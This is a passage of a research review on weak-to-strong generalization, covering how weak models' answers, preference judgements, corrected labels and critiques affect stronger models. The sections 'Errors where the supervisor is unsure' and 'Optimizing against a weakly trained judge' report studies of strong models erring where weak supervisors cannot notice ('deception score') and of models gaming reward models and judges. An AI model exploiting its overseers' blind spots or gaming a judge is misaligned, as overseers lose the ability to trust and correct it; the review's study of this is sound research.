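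*InterviewSim* (2026) used interviews with real people to make Qwen3-8B answer as each of them would. Fine-tuning a small add-on to the model for each person matched that person's personality better than putting 100 interview examples in the prompt (77.8% similarity versus 74.8%), but more of the answers contradicted what the person had said (16.6% versus 13.8%). The differences are small, but they fit the idea behind refinement, which is to put examples in the prompt when the content matters.

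### Analogies and biographies

Explaining science through analogies is closer to a task people might want a superhuman model to do. Llama-2-7B wrote the training answers, and GPT-3.5 was again the student. The judge scored each explanation from 0 to 10.

| Answers used for training | Accuracy | Use of analogies |
|---|---|---|
| None (untuned) | 9.93 | 0.30 |
| Llama's own | 9.42 | 9.28 |
| Rewritten from examples | 9.92 | 2.36 |
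| Infer-and-respond | 9.82 | 9.86 |

Naive fine-tuning did well here but lost half a point of accuracy. Refinement from examples mostly failed, because its students rarely used analogies. Somerstep and colleagues suggest that a weak model's skill with analogies depends on how well it understands the subject, which would contradict the theory's assumption that style and content are independent.

Infer-and-respond scored best, but one of its rewritten answers still contains a physics error. Asked about the principle of least action, Llama, the weak model, compared a physical system to a river that minimizes its total energy on the way down a mountain. This confuses energy with action, which is kinetic energy minus potential energy, added up over the whole path. GPT-3.5's rewritten answer has a better analogy, about finding the quickest route across a crowded city, but it also describes objects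 as minimizing "energy or action". The strong model either kept this confusion from Llama's answer or already had it.

It is also unclear what the weak labels contributed to the success of infer-and-respond. GPT-3.5 inferred from Llama's answers that the explanations should be "friendly and engaging, using relatable examples and metaphors", but a person could have written that description without collecting any weak answers.

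In another experiment, researchers tried to make the student write about women more often when asked for stories about people in male-dominated jobs. They had a GPT model write biographies of 52 famous women and then insert factual errors. One corrupted biography described the astronomer Vera Rubin as a botanist with a Nobel Prize in Literature. Infer-and-respond backfired on this task because the biographies got the women's achievements wrong and the strong model picked up harmful attitudes from them, so the researchers instead asked the strong model to improve each biography.

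| Student and training | Accuracy (0–10) | Share of stories about women |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5, untuned | 8.97 | 71% |
| GPT-3.5, corrupted biographies | 7.80 | 100% |
| GPT-3.5, improved biographies | 9.03 | 96% |
| GPT-4o-mini, untuned | 8.76 | 92% |
| GPT-4o-mini, corrupted biographies | 6.81 | 100% |
| GPT-4o-mini, improved biographies | 8.77 | 98% |

The accuracy test asked about the same 52 women whose false biographies the students had trained on. A score of 7.80 is surprisingly high for such a test, and suggests that GPT-3.5 still used much of its own knowledge when a question named the woman directly. Some improvements were incomplete. One rewritten biography of the engineer Judith Love Cohen restored her profession but kept an invented rescue of a ship in the Arctic.

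### Mathematics

The method helps less when the student must learn a skill rather than a style. In mathematics, Somerstep and colleagues used weak models' solutions taken from Yang and colleagues' work, with three examples in the prompt for GSM8K and two for MATH. GPT-4o marked a solution correct only if both its reasoning and its final answer matched the answer key. Naive fine-tuning often lowered the student's accuracy, and refinement did little to improve GPT-4o-mini.

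The early version of the paper states that its theory doesn't cover the transfer of objective skills from a weaker model to a stronger one. In the pirate experiment, the supervisor has something that the untuned student lacks. It is much less clear what a model worse at mathematics than GPT-4o-mini could teach it, except perhaps a preferred layout.

### Ordinary chat answers

Two other groups have trained open models on weak models' answers to general chat questions, with no special style to learn. *Contrastive Weak-to-strong Generalization* (2025) uses supervisors with 3 billion parameters, each from the same family as its student. The supervisor was an ordinary chat model in one condition and had gone through additional preference training in another. The table gives length-adjusted win rates on AlpacaEval 2, as percentages.

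| Model | Qwen2.5-7B as student | Llama3-8B as student |
|---|---|---|
| Untuned student | 32.3 | 28.1 |
| Ordinary supervisor | 13.8 | 20.2 |
| Student trained on its answers | 17.8 | 13.7 |
| Supervisor after preference training | 29.4 | 31.4 |
| Student trained on its answers | 33.0 | 28.7 |

Training on the ordinary supervisors' answers roughly halved the students' win rates. The Qwen student still beat its supervisor, but the Llama student did not. After the extra preference training, the supervisors were about as good on this test as the untuned students. Training on their answers raised the students' win rates by less than a point, and the Llama student again scored below its supervisor. Adding the confidence loss to naive fine-tuning gave win rates of 21.2 for Qwen and 16.7 for Llama, far below those of the untuned models.

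Naive fine-tuning also weakened the students' other abilities. On GSM8K, the Qwen student's score fell from 80.4% to 75.3% and the Llama student's from 75.3% to 71.1%. Scores also fell on all six other tests, which covered general knowledge, common sense and mathematics.

The paper's own method changes how the supervisor writes by favoring tokens that its preference training made more likely, much like the reward that Feng and colleagues use. Naive fine-tuning on these answers raised the win rates to 38.7 for Qwen and 33.7 for Llama and barely changed the results on the other tests. A small model's text can therefore improve a larger model, but a human supervisor could use neither this method nor that reward.

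Geng, Ivison and colleagues (2025), in *The Delta Learning Hypothesis*, found similar damage. They took a large set of chat answers, removed those from models rated near or above Llama-3.2-3B, and fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B on the better answers among the rest. The fine-tuned model's average over eight tests fell from 63.9 to 56.1, and its AlpacaEval 2 score fell from 24.9 to 8.9.

Some of that loss may come from fine-tuning itself rather than from the weakness of the answers. When Geng and colleagues trained the same model on answers it had written, its average fell to 62.7. The questions were different, so the comparison is rough, but it suggests that fine-tuning alone accounts for about one of the eight points lost.

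Another of their experiments shows how far a student moves towards its labels. Llama-3.2-3B normally used 5.9 bold headings per answer. After training on answers with three headings it used 4.4, and after training on answers with two it used 2.9. Both results fall between its original number and the number in the labels, as in the theorem about blending. But after training on answers with nine headings it used 24.6, which is more than any blend of 5.9 and nine could produce.

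The students in all of these chat and style experiments were already instruction-tuned. Before fine-tuning in the pirate experiment, GPT-3.5 scored about 9 out of 10 for content, so the experiment could show a drop but little improvement. A model that has only been pretrained has more to learn from a weak supervisor, including how to answer a question at all, and might benefit more from the same text.

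### The limits of refinement

In their later paper, *Limitations of refinement methods for weak to strong generalization*, Somerstep and colleagues prove, again for a mixture of hidden concepts, that refinement is generally not the best possible use of weak answers. Naive fine-tuning and refinement both leave an error that more training data can't remove.

For naive fine-tuning, the reason is the same as before. For refinement, the error comes from misreading the examples. Let $q(j)$ be the share of answers that should use concept $j$, and $P(k\mid j)$ the probability that the strong model infers concept $k$ from examples of concept $j$. The share of rewritten answers that use concept $k$ is then

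$$\hat q(k) = \sum_j q(j)\,P(k\mid j).$$

Suppose every answer should sound like a pirate, but the strong model recognises the pirate voice in only 90% of prompts. Then 10% of the rewritten answers will be in another voice, however many answers it rewrites. In the earlier theorem, the error vanishes as the number of examples in each prompt grows. When that number is fixed, some uncertainty about the concept normally remains.

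Asking the strong model to correct the weak answer has a similar limitation. It works well when weak answers given under the right concept look very different from those given under any other concept. It works badly when the supervisor makes kinds of errors that the strong model doesn't expect, because those errors can make the right concept look like a different one.

The paper also describes an idealized procedure that does reach the target:

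1. Separate the strong model's answers into concepts.
2. Do the same for the weak supervisor's answers, and note how often each concept occurs.
3. Match each concept in the weak answers to the most similar concept in the strong ones.
4. Combine the supervisor's proportions with the strong model's content.

Somerstep and colleagues tested a simple version on GPT-4o-mini with four weak supervisors. They grouped the strong model's answers into clusters, found the cluster most similar to the weak answers, and fine-tuned the strong model on it. The strong model learned the desired persona and stayed accurate. Naive fine-tuning lowered accuracy, and refinement kept accuracy but passed on only part of the persona. The task was easy, though, because the test assumed that the strong model already used the desired persona in some of its answers, so the procedure only had to find them. GPT-3.5, by contrast,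 would almost never answer as a pirate without a prompt.

The paper also reports that, on GSM8K, GPT-3.5 learned no mathematical reasoning from naive fine-tuning on weak solutions. Refinement worked better, but not as well as training on GPT-4o's solutions. That gap may overstate how much of GPT-3.5's existing ability refinement fails to draw out, because GPT-4o is a stronger model and its solutions could have taught GPT-3.5 something new.

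The authors warn that their procedure may be impractical for tasks such as mathematical reasoning, partly because the matching step requires each concept in the weak answers to resemble its strong counterpart more than any other concept. A bad pirate impression meets this requirement because it still sounds more like a pirate than like an assistant. But if the concepts are "sound proof" and "convincing but flawed proof", a weak model's attempts at sound proofs may look more like the flawed ones, and the procedure would then train the student to write flawed proofs.

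## Can weak preference judgements train open-ended behaviour?

A weak model's choices between pairs of responses can improve a strong model's writing, and they usually work better as training data than the weak model's own answers. The gains are clearest when the responses come from a fixed dataset. There is much less evidence on cases where the strong model keeps writing new responses for a weakly trained judge to score, and some of that evidence is discouraging.

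### From a choice to a written answer

A preference label has only two possible values, as in the converted SciQ questions, but the student that learns from it writes free text. This avoids the main problem with written weak labels, which is that the student learns to reproduce the supervisor's wording and mistakes. Suppose one response says that alpha decay is the least dangerous kind because skin stops the particles, and another says it is because the particles are the lightest. A supervisor that couldn't have written the first response might still recognise it as better. People can also supply these labels.

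The supervisor might still choose the false explanation because it sounds simpler, and if both responses are bad, it can't supply a good one.

The usual procedure has three steps:

1. The experimenters train the weak model on pairs of responses that people have compared.
2. The weak model picks the better response in each of many new pairs.
3. The strong model trains on those choices.

The third step can take two routes. The first is the usual reinforcement learning against a reward model, except that the reward model learns from the weak model's choices. A penalty keeps the strong model close to its original behaviour. The second route, direct preference optimization (DPO), has no separate reward model and trains the strong model on the pairs themselves. For a prompt $x$, a preferred response $y^+$ and a rejected response $y^-$, the loss is

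$$L_{\text{DPO}} = -\log\sigma\left(\beta\log\frac{p(y^+\mid x)}{p_{\text{ref}}(y^+\mid x)} - \beta\log\frac{p(y^-\mid x)}{p_{\text{ref}}(y^-\mid x)}\right).$$

Here $p$ is the probability that the student gives to a response, and $p_{\text{ref}}$ is the probability from a frozen copy of the student made before this training. Each logarithm is positive if training has made that response more likely and negative if less likely. The function $\sigma$ turns the difference into a probability, as it does in a reward model. A larger $\beta$ keeps the student closer to the frozen copy, because a smaller change is then enough to make the loss low.

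The student and the frozen copy start out identical, so the loss starts at $\log 2 \approx 0.69$. Suppose $\beta$ is 0.5 and the student then doubles the probability of the better response and halves that of the worse one. The loss falls to 0.41 if the weak model ranked the pair correctly, but rises to 1.10 if it ranked them the wrong way round. The loss takes only the order of the two responses from the weak model, so a wrong label pushes the student away from a good answer as strongly as a right label pushes it towards one.

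### Labels from a very small model

Tao and Li (2024), in *Your Weak LLM is Secretly a Strong Teacher for Alignment*, tested this with a supervisor of only 125 million parameters, OPT-125M. Their main dataset was HH-RLHF, in which crowd workers chose the more helpful and harmless of two replies in a conversation. They trained the supervisor on the human choices in part of the data and had it label the rest. The students were OPT models with 1.3 to 13 billion parameters, plus three 7-billion-parameter models from other families. Each student first learned to write the replies that the supervisor preferred and then trained on the labelled pairs with DPO.

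For comparison, Tao and Li trained the same models on the same pairs with the human labels. They scored the students' replies with a "gold" reward model, a large separate model that stands in for human judgement. Students trained on weak labels scored about as well as students trained on human labels, and sometimes better. The same held for summaries of Reddit posts. When GPT-4 compared replies to 100 prompts, the weak-label version of each of the five students tested had a win rate close to 50% against the human-label version.

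This looks very different from the original reward-modelling experiment, where naive fine-tuning recovered only about 10% of the gap. Tao and Li argue that accuracy on human preference labels is a questionable measure because the labels are noisy. For example, when a user asked which vegetables offer the most health benefits, the crowd worker preferred a reply that only asked what the user meant, while OPT-125M preferred one that suggested kale, broccoli, cauliflower and cabbage. When the supervisor and the crowd workers disagreed, the gold model agreed with the supervisor 44% of the time.

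Another of their experiments suggests that the labels mattered surprisingly little. They trained OPT-1.3B on all the weak labels, then only on those that matched the human choice, and finally only on those that contradicted it.

| Weak labels used | Agreement with human labels | Gold reward |
|---|---|---|
| None (pretrained model) | – | about 2.2 |
| All | 60.6% | 4.84 |
| Only those that match | 100% | 4.78 |
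| Only those that contradict | 0% | 4.01 |

Training on choices that all contradicted the crowd workers' still produced 69% of the improvement. The student had only been pretrained, so it had not yet learned to reply like an assistant, and either reply in a pair could teach it that. In the human-labelled data, the average gold reward was 5.77 for preferred replies and 4.23 for rejected ones. The best student's reward of 4.84 is between the two, roughly what it might have scored by imitating a random mixture of replies.

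That would also explain why OPT-125M, OPT-1.3B, Llama-3-8B and GPT-4 all produced similar results when supervising the same student. Tao and Li conclude that a supervisor's size has little effect on the quality of its feedback, but the test may not be sensitive enough to show the effect.

### Weighting labels by confidence

*When Weak LLMs Speak with Confidence, Preference Alignment Gets Stronger* (Afzali, Jeon and Brbić, 2026) uses a stricter baseline. It compares the student with a version that has learned to write the preferred responses but has had no preference training. The score is the share of prompts on which a separate reward model rates the student's response higher than the baseline's, so 50% means no improvement.

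Their method gives more weight to the choices the supervisor is sure of. If $q$ is the supervisor's probability that its preferred response really is the better one, then the pair's loss is multiplied by

$$C = 2q - 1.$$

A choice made with 95% confidence has a weight of 0.9, one made with 55% confidence has a weight of 0.1, and one made with 50% confidence has no effect. The table shows average scores over four student sizes in each model family, with OPT-125M or Qwen2.5-0.5B as the supervisor.

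| Task and model family | Human labels | Weak labels | Weak labels, weighted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chat, OPT | 59.9% | 61.2% | 64.8% |
| Chat, Qwen2.5 | 67.3% | 68.1% | 73.1% |
| Summaries, OPT | 55.2% | 50.0% | 58.2% |
| Summaries, Qwen2.5 | 58.1% | 58.7% | 63.4% |

Training on unweighted weak labels did not improve the OPT students' summaries on average, and the smallest student fell to 44.7%, below its starting point. With weighting, the same student reached 59.5%.

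The weighted method also uses a better supervisor, which accounts for some of the difference. Tao and Li infer a weak model's preferences from how preference training changed the probability of each response. When Afzali and colleagues tested this approach with OPT-125M on the chat data, the model's choices agreed with people's only 52% of the time. Agreement rose to 64% when they gave the model an output layer that scores responses directly. The weighting seems to help as well, since in one comparison the average score dropped from 72.7% to 69.4% with a formula that kept every weight at 0.5 or above.

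Labels only slightly more accurate than chance surprisingly did as well as human labels on chat. The crowd workers' choices may be poor predictors of the scoring model's ratings, or preference training could change something else that raises those ratings, such as length. The percentages for human and weak labels also may not be directly comparable, because the students started from different models. One had been trained to write the responses people preferred and the other to write those the supervisor preferred, and Afzali and colleagues appear to have scored each student against its own starting model.

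Weighting also helped the largest Qwen student least. On chat, it added 7.5 points for the 1.5-billion-parameter student and 10 points for the next size up, but it lowered the 14-billion-parameter student's score by 0.8 points. These are single runs, so the individual differences are uncertain. Still, the largest student is the closest of these to the intended use of weak supervision, where the student is far more capable than the supervisor.

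### Using what preference training changed

The methods described so far use a weak model as a judge. *Weak-to-Strong Preference Optimization* (2024) instead trains a strong model to reproduce the change that preference training made in a weak one, much as Feng and colleagues did with reinforcement learning on mathematics. The paper tests the strong model on chat requests, general knowledge and mathematics, to check that it is not merely imitating the weak one.

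*Contrastive Weak-to-strong Generalization* uses the same kind of change to write better training answers. At each step, the weak model scores a possible next token $v$ as

$$s(v) = (1-\alpha)\log\frac{w_{\text{after}}(v)}{w_{\text{before}}(v)} + \alpha\log w_{\text{after}}(v),$$

where $w_{\text{before}}$ and $w_{\text{after}}$ are its probabilities before and after preference training. Suppose training raised one token from 10% to 20% and left another at 30%. The weak model would normally favour the second token. With $\alpha = 0.5$, the first scores −0.46 and the second −0.60, so the first becomes the favourite. The method excludes tokens that the trained weak model considers very unlikely, since a large ratio between two tiny probabilities means little.

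The strong model first learns to write these answers, a step that already raised its win rates. It then trains with DPO on pairs of one such answer and one of its own. The method always treats the weak model's answer as the better one, without comparing the two.

The paper tests both methods, along with Tao and Li's, on strong models that were already chat assistants, using supervisors with 3 billion parameters. The table gives length-adjusted win rates on AlpacaEval 2 and ordinary win rates on Arena-Hard, a set of difficult user requests.

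| Method | Qwen2.5-7B, AlpacaEval 2 | Qwen2.5-7B, Arena-Hard | Llama3-8B, AlpacaEval 2 | Llama3-8B, Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untuned strong model | 32.3 | 40.1 | 28.1 | 25.2 |
| Supervisor after preference training | 29.4 | 44.3 | 31.4 | 29.3 |
| Tao and Li's method | 36.8 | 52.0 | 30.8 | 34.0 |
| *Weak-to-Strong Preference Optimization* | 18.6 | 33.7 | 17.3 | 16.9 |
| Contrastive method, both steps | 43.0 | 61.2 | 38.3 | 43.3 |

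These results for Tao and Li's method are better evidence than Tao and Li's own experiment, because the students here already knew how to reply to a user. Training on the weak models' preference judgements improved both students on both tests. The students beat their supervisors in three of the four comparisons and fell just short in the other. Fine-tuning on the same supervisors' written answers had raised the AlpacaEval 2 win rates by less than a point, so the weak models' judgements were more useful here than their answers.

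The contrastive method did best, and it left general abilities almost unchanged. On school mathematics, the Qwen student's score went from 80.4% to 80.2% and the Llama student's from 75.3% to 75.7%. This reduces the concern that the second step might teach a strong model to replace its own correct answers with weaker ones. But part of the improvement in chat probably comes from longer answers. The Qwen student's win rate on AlpacaEval 2 rose by 21.7 points without the adjustment for length and by only 10.7 points with it. Both chat tests also use language models as judges, which have their own biases.

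*Weak-to-Strong Preference Optimization* left both students with win rates well below those they had before tuning. The developers of a competing method ran this comparison and may not have found the best settings for it, so the result is only moderate evidence against training open-ended behaviour on weak preference judgements. The students' mathematics suffered less than their win rates, falling only two to three points on school-level problems.

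*Selective Preference Optimization via Token-Level Reward Function Estimation* (2024) uses the weak model only to select which tokens in each response the strong model should train on. The rationale is that finding the useful parts of a response takes less ability than judging the whole.

### Errors where the supervisor is unsure

A good average score can hide errors where a weak supervisor is least able to notice them. Yang, Shen and colleagues (2024), in *Super(ficial)-alignment*, tested whether errors tend to be concentrated there. They used a weak model to teach a strong one to prefer harmless responses, while also training the strong model on a competing objective. In some runs this was an explicit reward for harmful choices, and in others it was additional training on helpfulness, which can conflict with harmlessness. The models ranged from the smallest GPT-2 to Llama-3-70B.

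They compared each student with one trained on the weak labels alone, and looked for test items that the conflict had caused it to get wrong. They then sorted these new errors by what each model "knew". A model counted as knowing the answer if, after training on correct labels, it gave the right answer with at least 75% confidence. Their deception score is the proportion of new errors that fall on items the strong model knows and the weak one doesn't:

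$$\text{deception score} = \frac{\text{new errors that the strong model knows and the weak model doesn't}}{\text{all new errors}}.$$

When the students were reward models, the score was around 0.2 or higher in every case, and sometimes above 0.5 with the smallest supervisor. It rose as the capability gap widened. The pattern was similar when the students trained on the supervisor's choices without its probabilities.

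The word "deception" suggests that the student identifies gaps in its supervisor's knowledge and exploits them. Yang, Shen and colleagues consider this likely, partly because the score rose faster than the share of items that only the strong model knew. A simpler explanation is that the weak model's labels are often wrong or close to 50% on items it doesn't know, so they do little to hold the student to the original goal. The second objective would then outweigh that goal most easily on those items, even if the student couldn't identify the gaps.

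The results of the attempted remedies also fit this explanation. Using only labels that were both correct and confident did not help, perhaps because it left the student with no supervision on the unfamiliar items. Bootstrapping through a model of intermediate size lowered the score somewhat, and such a model presumably labels some of those items correctly. Whatever the cause, the supervisor would still tend to miss these errors if it checked the student's work.

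### Optimizing against a weakly trained judge

Burns and colleagues left open what happens when an assistant trains against a reward model that learned from weak labels. This training could undo a good result from the reward model. *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (2023) describes how optimizing a model against a fixed reward model almost always raises its score from that reward model, but doesn't always produce responses that people like better. For example, a reward model may have learned that good explanations tend to be long. A student that tries many responses will then get higher scores for longer ones and start to pad its answers.

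The positive results above mostly avoid this risk because the supervisor judged a fixed set of responses, and the student never generated new ones for it to judge.

*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) studies errors that a reward model makes in learning its labels. It lists errors in the labels themselves, which are the main concern with a weak supervisor, as a limitation it does not address.

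A full test would train a reward model on weak labels, optimize a strong model against it, and compare the resulting text with that of the supervisor, the untuned model and a model trained on good labels. Osooli, Batool and colleagues (2026) ran the closest published experiment in *Evaluating Risks in Weak-to-Strong Alignment*. They used Llama models for the supervisor and the student, and trained each by ordinary fine-tuning or reinforcement learning, which gives four combinations. When they trained the student by reinforcement learning, they used a reward model trained on the supervisor's choices.

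The students were tested on pairs of responses that people had compared, most of them about harmlessness. A model's confidence in a response depends on how much more probability it assigns to that response than to the other, averaged over tokens. An error counts as a blind spot if the student's confidence in the correct response is below 25% while the supervisor is undecided (between 25% and 75%). The table shows the share of the student's errors that were blind spots.

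| Dataset | Supervisor's training | Fine-tuned student | Student trained by reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| PKU-SafeRLHF | Fine-tuning | 0.2% | 1.9% |
| PKU-SafeRLHF | Reinforcement learning | 0.6% | 45.7% |
| HH-RLHF | Fine-tuning | 2.3% | 16.2% |
| HH-RLHF | Reinforcement learning | 4.0% | 7.3% |

Reinforcement learning raised the share in all four comparisons, though by very different amounts. Neither way of training the supervisor is clearly safer, because their ranking reversed between the two datasets.

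Osooli and colleagues found that blind spots were most common among students whose confidence varied most from item to item, with a rank correlation of 0.93 over the eight settings. They suggest using this variation as an early warning sign. Some of the correlation follows from the definitions, because a student whose confidence stays near 50% can't be confidently wrong. In the most extreme comparison (0.6% against 45.7%), the confidence of the student trained by reinforcement learning was about two and a half times as spread out. Reinforcement learning may therefore have made the students more confident in general, rather than specifically where the supervisor is weak.

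The study also measures only how the students rank existing responses and doesn't show how well they write their own. It reports blind spots as a share of errors, so a student with a high share could still make fewer errors overall.

Training a student against a weakly trained reward model may fail because the student's writing changes during optimization, and the reward model then has to judge text unlike its training data. In *When In-Distribution Gains Fail*, Le, Cao and colleagues (2026) trained 8-billion-parameter reward models on one preference dataset, using labels from supervisors with 1 to 1.7 billion parameters, and tested them on other datasets about the same broad quality, such as helpfulness. They did not optimize a student against these reward models.

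The student reward models often outperformed their supervisors on new examples from the dataset they were trained on, but did so less reliably on other datasets. In one case, naive fine-tuning put the student 1.5 points ahead of its supervisor on the original dataset and only 0.5 points ahead on another. Adding the confidence loss did not solve the problem. One student trained with it had a PGR of 1,538% on one dataset, mostly because the gap between the supervisor and the strong ceiling was so narrow, and scored below its supervisor on a different dataset.

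Le and colleagues suspect that training on weak labels replaces general features from pretraining with features specific to one dataset. To counter this, they add a penalty when the student's internal representation of a response drifts too far from the original pretrained model's. In one setting, the penalty increased the student's lead over its supervisor on an unfamiliar dataset from 0.6 to 4.4 points. But another student remained 2.6 points below its supervisor on unfamiliar data even with the penalty.

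A judge that is accurate on existing text may still be a poor guide for training. Raychev, Lile and Rafailov (2026), in *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models*, studied this in creative writing, where many different answers are acceptable. They trained a 32-billion-parameter reference model to predict which of two Reddit stories had received more votes, and it agreed with the votes on 79% of held-out pairs. They then trained smaller judges, with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters, on the reference model's choices. Finally, they had a writing model write two stories for each prompt, trained it on the judge's choice between them, and repeated the process with new prompts.

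Some of the judges reasoned in writing before they chose, and others gave only a verdict. The reasoning judges agreed with the reference model more often on existing stories. But in seven of eight matched settings, the writing models trained by verdict-only judges reached higher peak ratings from the reference model. When the judge and the writing model each had 4 billion parameters, the writing model's rating peaked at 961 under the verdict-only judge and 803 under the reasoning judge, on a scale like the one used to rank chess players. Under the reasoning judge, the rating later fell to 501, below the 542 reached at the same point by a writing model whose judge had received no special training.

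This comparison may be biased towards the verdict-only judges. The reference model was also a verdict-only judge trained in the same way, so it may share some of their preferences, and a limited follow-up with a different judge was inconclusive. The decline from 803 to 501 is harder to dismiss because it occurred under a single judge. Wang (2026), in *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?*, found something similar in school mathematics, where judges accepted more and more answers from the models they were training, but the models' accuracy on new problems did not detectably improve.

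Neither experiment is a strict test of weak supervision, in which the supervisor is less capable than the model it trains. The story judges learned from a larger model's choices, and most of the mathematics judges were larger than the models they trained. The story experiments do give some idea of how much a judge's size matters, because the writing kept improving as the verdict-only judges got larger, even when they were larger than the 4-billion-parameter writing model.

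## Do critiques or corrected labels work better than weak answers?

Critiques and corrected labels can both improve on training with a weak model's answers alone, but the evidence for corrected labels is stronger. When the strong model proposes replacement answers and the weak supervisor accepts or rejects them, the student improves more than it does with preference training, though usually by only a few points. Critiques from a weak model also help a strong model revise its answers, but it's unclear how much of the improvement comes from the critique rather than from having a second attempt. The main method for training on critiques also uses correct answers to decide which critiques to keep.

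### Replacing poor demonstrations

When a strong model rewrites weak answers using examples in its prompt, the supervisor has no say in the result. Ye, Laidlaw and Steinhardt (2025), in *Iterative Label Refinement Matters More Than Preference Optimization Under Weak Supervision*, give it one. Their method starts with a set of weak answers and repeats these steps:

1. Split the answers into two halves and train a copy of the strong model on each.
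2. Have each copy answer the questions from the half it did not train on, since it may have memorised the mistakes in its own half.
3. Ask the weak supervisor to compare each new answer with the existing one.
4. Replace the existing answer if the supervisor prefers the new one. At most 15% of the answers change in each round, starting with those the supervisor is most confident about.
5. Train a fresh copy of the strong model on the updated set.

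Suppose 30% of the existing answers and 40% of the new ones are correct, independently of each other. If the supervisor compared every pair and chose correctly 80% of the time when only one answer was right, 49% of the chosen answers would be correct. If it chose correctly 60% of the time, 40% would be correct, the same as replacing every existing answer with the new one.

In practice, replacing answers without consulting a judge made the student worse. Ye and colleagues suggest this is model collapse, a decline that can occur when models train on unfiltered model output. Zhou and colleagues saw a similar decline when a trained student relabelled all of its data. So even a poor judge may help more than the arithmetic implies, perhaps because the method acts first on its most confident choices.

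Somerstep and colleagues prove that refinement leaves an error that more data can't remove, but their proof doesn't cover a supervisor that gives new feedback in every round.

### Refinement against preference training

Ye and colleagues tested the method on school mathematics (GSM8K), database queries (BIRD) and a mix of general instructions and unsafe requests that the model should refuse (SaferPaca). To simulate unreliable supervision, they trained a small model on correct answers and had it answer new questions. They trained another copy of the small model to choose between two responses. Each training pair contained a correct answer and a poor one from a partly trained version of the same model.

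The experiments covered four combinations of task and models, with supervisors of 2 or 7 billion parameters and students of 7 or 70 billion. In all four, students naively fine-tuned on the weak answers beat their supervisors but fell well short of the strong ceiling. This extends the basic effect to writing code and following general instructions.

They then compared refinement with several rounds of preference training by DPO, in which the weak judge chose between pairs of the student's own responses. DPO added little or nothing, and refinement did better in all four combinations. On GSM8K with the smaller models, Ye and colleagues report that accuracy over successive rounds rose from 36.5% to 37.9% with refinement, peaking at 38.5%, and fell from 35.9% to 34.1% with DPO. The gain from refinement is about 18 of the 1,319 test problems, which could be chance. The final difference between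 the methods is about 50 problems, and it is more convincing because all four comparisons favour refinement. In the other three combinations, all the scores stayed within a range of about six to eight points, so neither method changed the student dramatically.

DPO failed under different conditions from those in the earlier experiments, where weak preferences improved chat assistants. The earlier students started out as capable assistants and trained on a fixed set of pairs. Here the student had already learned some of the supervisor's mistakes, and it kept generating new responses for the weak judge to compare.

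Ye and colleagues trace the problem to the DPO setting that controls how far the student may move from its starting point. When they used correct answers to choose the better response, letting the student move far worked best. With the weak judge, the student learned the judge's errors when it could move far, but a tighter limit kept it too close to a starting model whose own errors needed correcting. Refinement avoids this trade-off because each round trains a fresh copy of the pretrained model.

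Some of refinement's advantage could also come from giving the judge an easier task. In DPO, the judge compares two responses from the same student, which may be similar in quality. In the first round of refinement, it compares the strong model's answer with the weak supervisor's, which is closer to the comparisons it trained on. The experimenters also skipped pairs that were too similar, such as two solutions with the same final answer. The paper did not test reinforcement learning with a separate reward model, so the results may not apply there.

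### People with little time

Ye and colleagues repeated the comparison with human supervisors. Crowd workers wrote 1,000 answers to general instructions, with one to two minutes for each. In other tasks, workers had 30 to 60 seconds to compare two responses. The student was a 70-billion-parameter Llama 3 model, and GPT-4o judged the results. Each method had two rounds, with 1,000 new comparisons per round.

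When one instruction asked for an explanation of "random forest", a worker described it as a natural forest that is missing from maps. The strong model explained the machine-learning method, and another worker chose that answer instead. For more than 20% of the questions in each round, workers were at least moderately confident that the model's answer was better.

Refinement improved the student steadily. DPO also helped, but the student improved either slowly, or quickly and then levelled off, depending on how much DPO let it change. All the scores were between about 40% and 50%, so the differences were modest. The test was also slightly unfair to some versions of DPO, because the researchers collected comparisons for only one setting and reused them for the others.

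The results of this experiment resembled the simulations in which the demonstrations were poor but the comparisons were reliable. Ye and colleagues conclude that people can still compare such answers fairly well under time pressure, so the experiment tests hurried writers more than weak judges. A superhuman model's code might be hard to compare even with plenty of time.

### Critiques of a frozen model

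A critic can help without being able to produce or recognise the right answer. For example, someone who couldn't explain why alpha decay is the least dangerous kind of radioactive decay could still ask what happens if a person swallows the source. Jin, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Weak Critics Make Strong Learners*, tested this kind of help without any training. The strong model answered a question, a weaker model commented on the answer, and the strong model revised it.

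They tested on IFEval, which checks whether a response follows explicit instructions such as a word limit, on the science questions of GPQA Diamond, and on the 2024 and 2025 AIME contests combined. On IFEval and GPQA Diamond, a 3.8-billion-parameter Phi-4 model critiqued a 14-billion-parameter one. On AIME, Qwen3-1.7B critiqued Qwen3-8B. With 16 attempts, a question counts as solved if any attempt is right.

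| Test | Strong model alone, one attempt | With critique, one attempt | Strong model alone, 16 attempts | With critique, 16 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IFEval | 61.6% | 72.1% | 77.8% | 90.8% |
| GPQA Diamond | 50.5% | 52.0% | 83.8% | 90.4% |
| AIME | 71.7% | 75.0% | 86.7% | 90.0% |

With one attempt, only the IFEval gain is large. The other gains amount to about three more correct answers out of 198 science questions and two more out of 60 AIME problems. The AIME result is still interesting because the critic scored only 40% on its own.

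The gain with 16 attempts on GPQA is harder to interpret. The questions have four options, so any comment that makes the model change its answer more often will tend to raise the chance that one of 16 attempts is right. Each attempt with a critique also requires two answers from the strong model, so eight attempts with critiques use as many answers as 16 without them. When the number of answers is equal in this way, scores with critiques are still much higher on IFEval (88.1% against 77.8%) and slightly higher on GPQA (86.4% against 83.8%), but lower on AIME (85.0% against 86.7%).

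IFEval responses are free text, but a program checks them. A response could obey a word limit and still be badly written or false, so the largest gain is in following instructions, not in the general quality of open-ended answers.

### Would the model do as well without the critic?

Jin and colleagues did not test what happens if the strong model revises its answer without a critique. Their closest test used deliberately bad critiques. For each question, they looked for a critique that had turned a correct answer into a wrong one and reused it for all the strong model's first answers. With 16 attempts, the IFEval score was 88.0%, so the bad critiques still produced about 10 of the 13 points gained with ordinary ones. On GPQA, the bad critiques produced no gain, and the score was 83.3%.

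The IFEval result suggests that much of the improvement comes from rereading the instructions. But revision with bad critiques isn't equivalent to revision without a critic. Some questions may have had no harmful critique to choose, and even a harmful one may have reminded the model of a requirement. The one-attempt scores are even less useful. The bad critiques gave 68.3% on IFEval and the selected good ones 73.8%, but with one attempt there is only one critique to choose from, so by the paper's description the two conditions should be the same.

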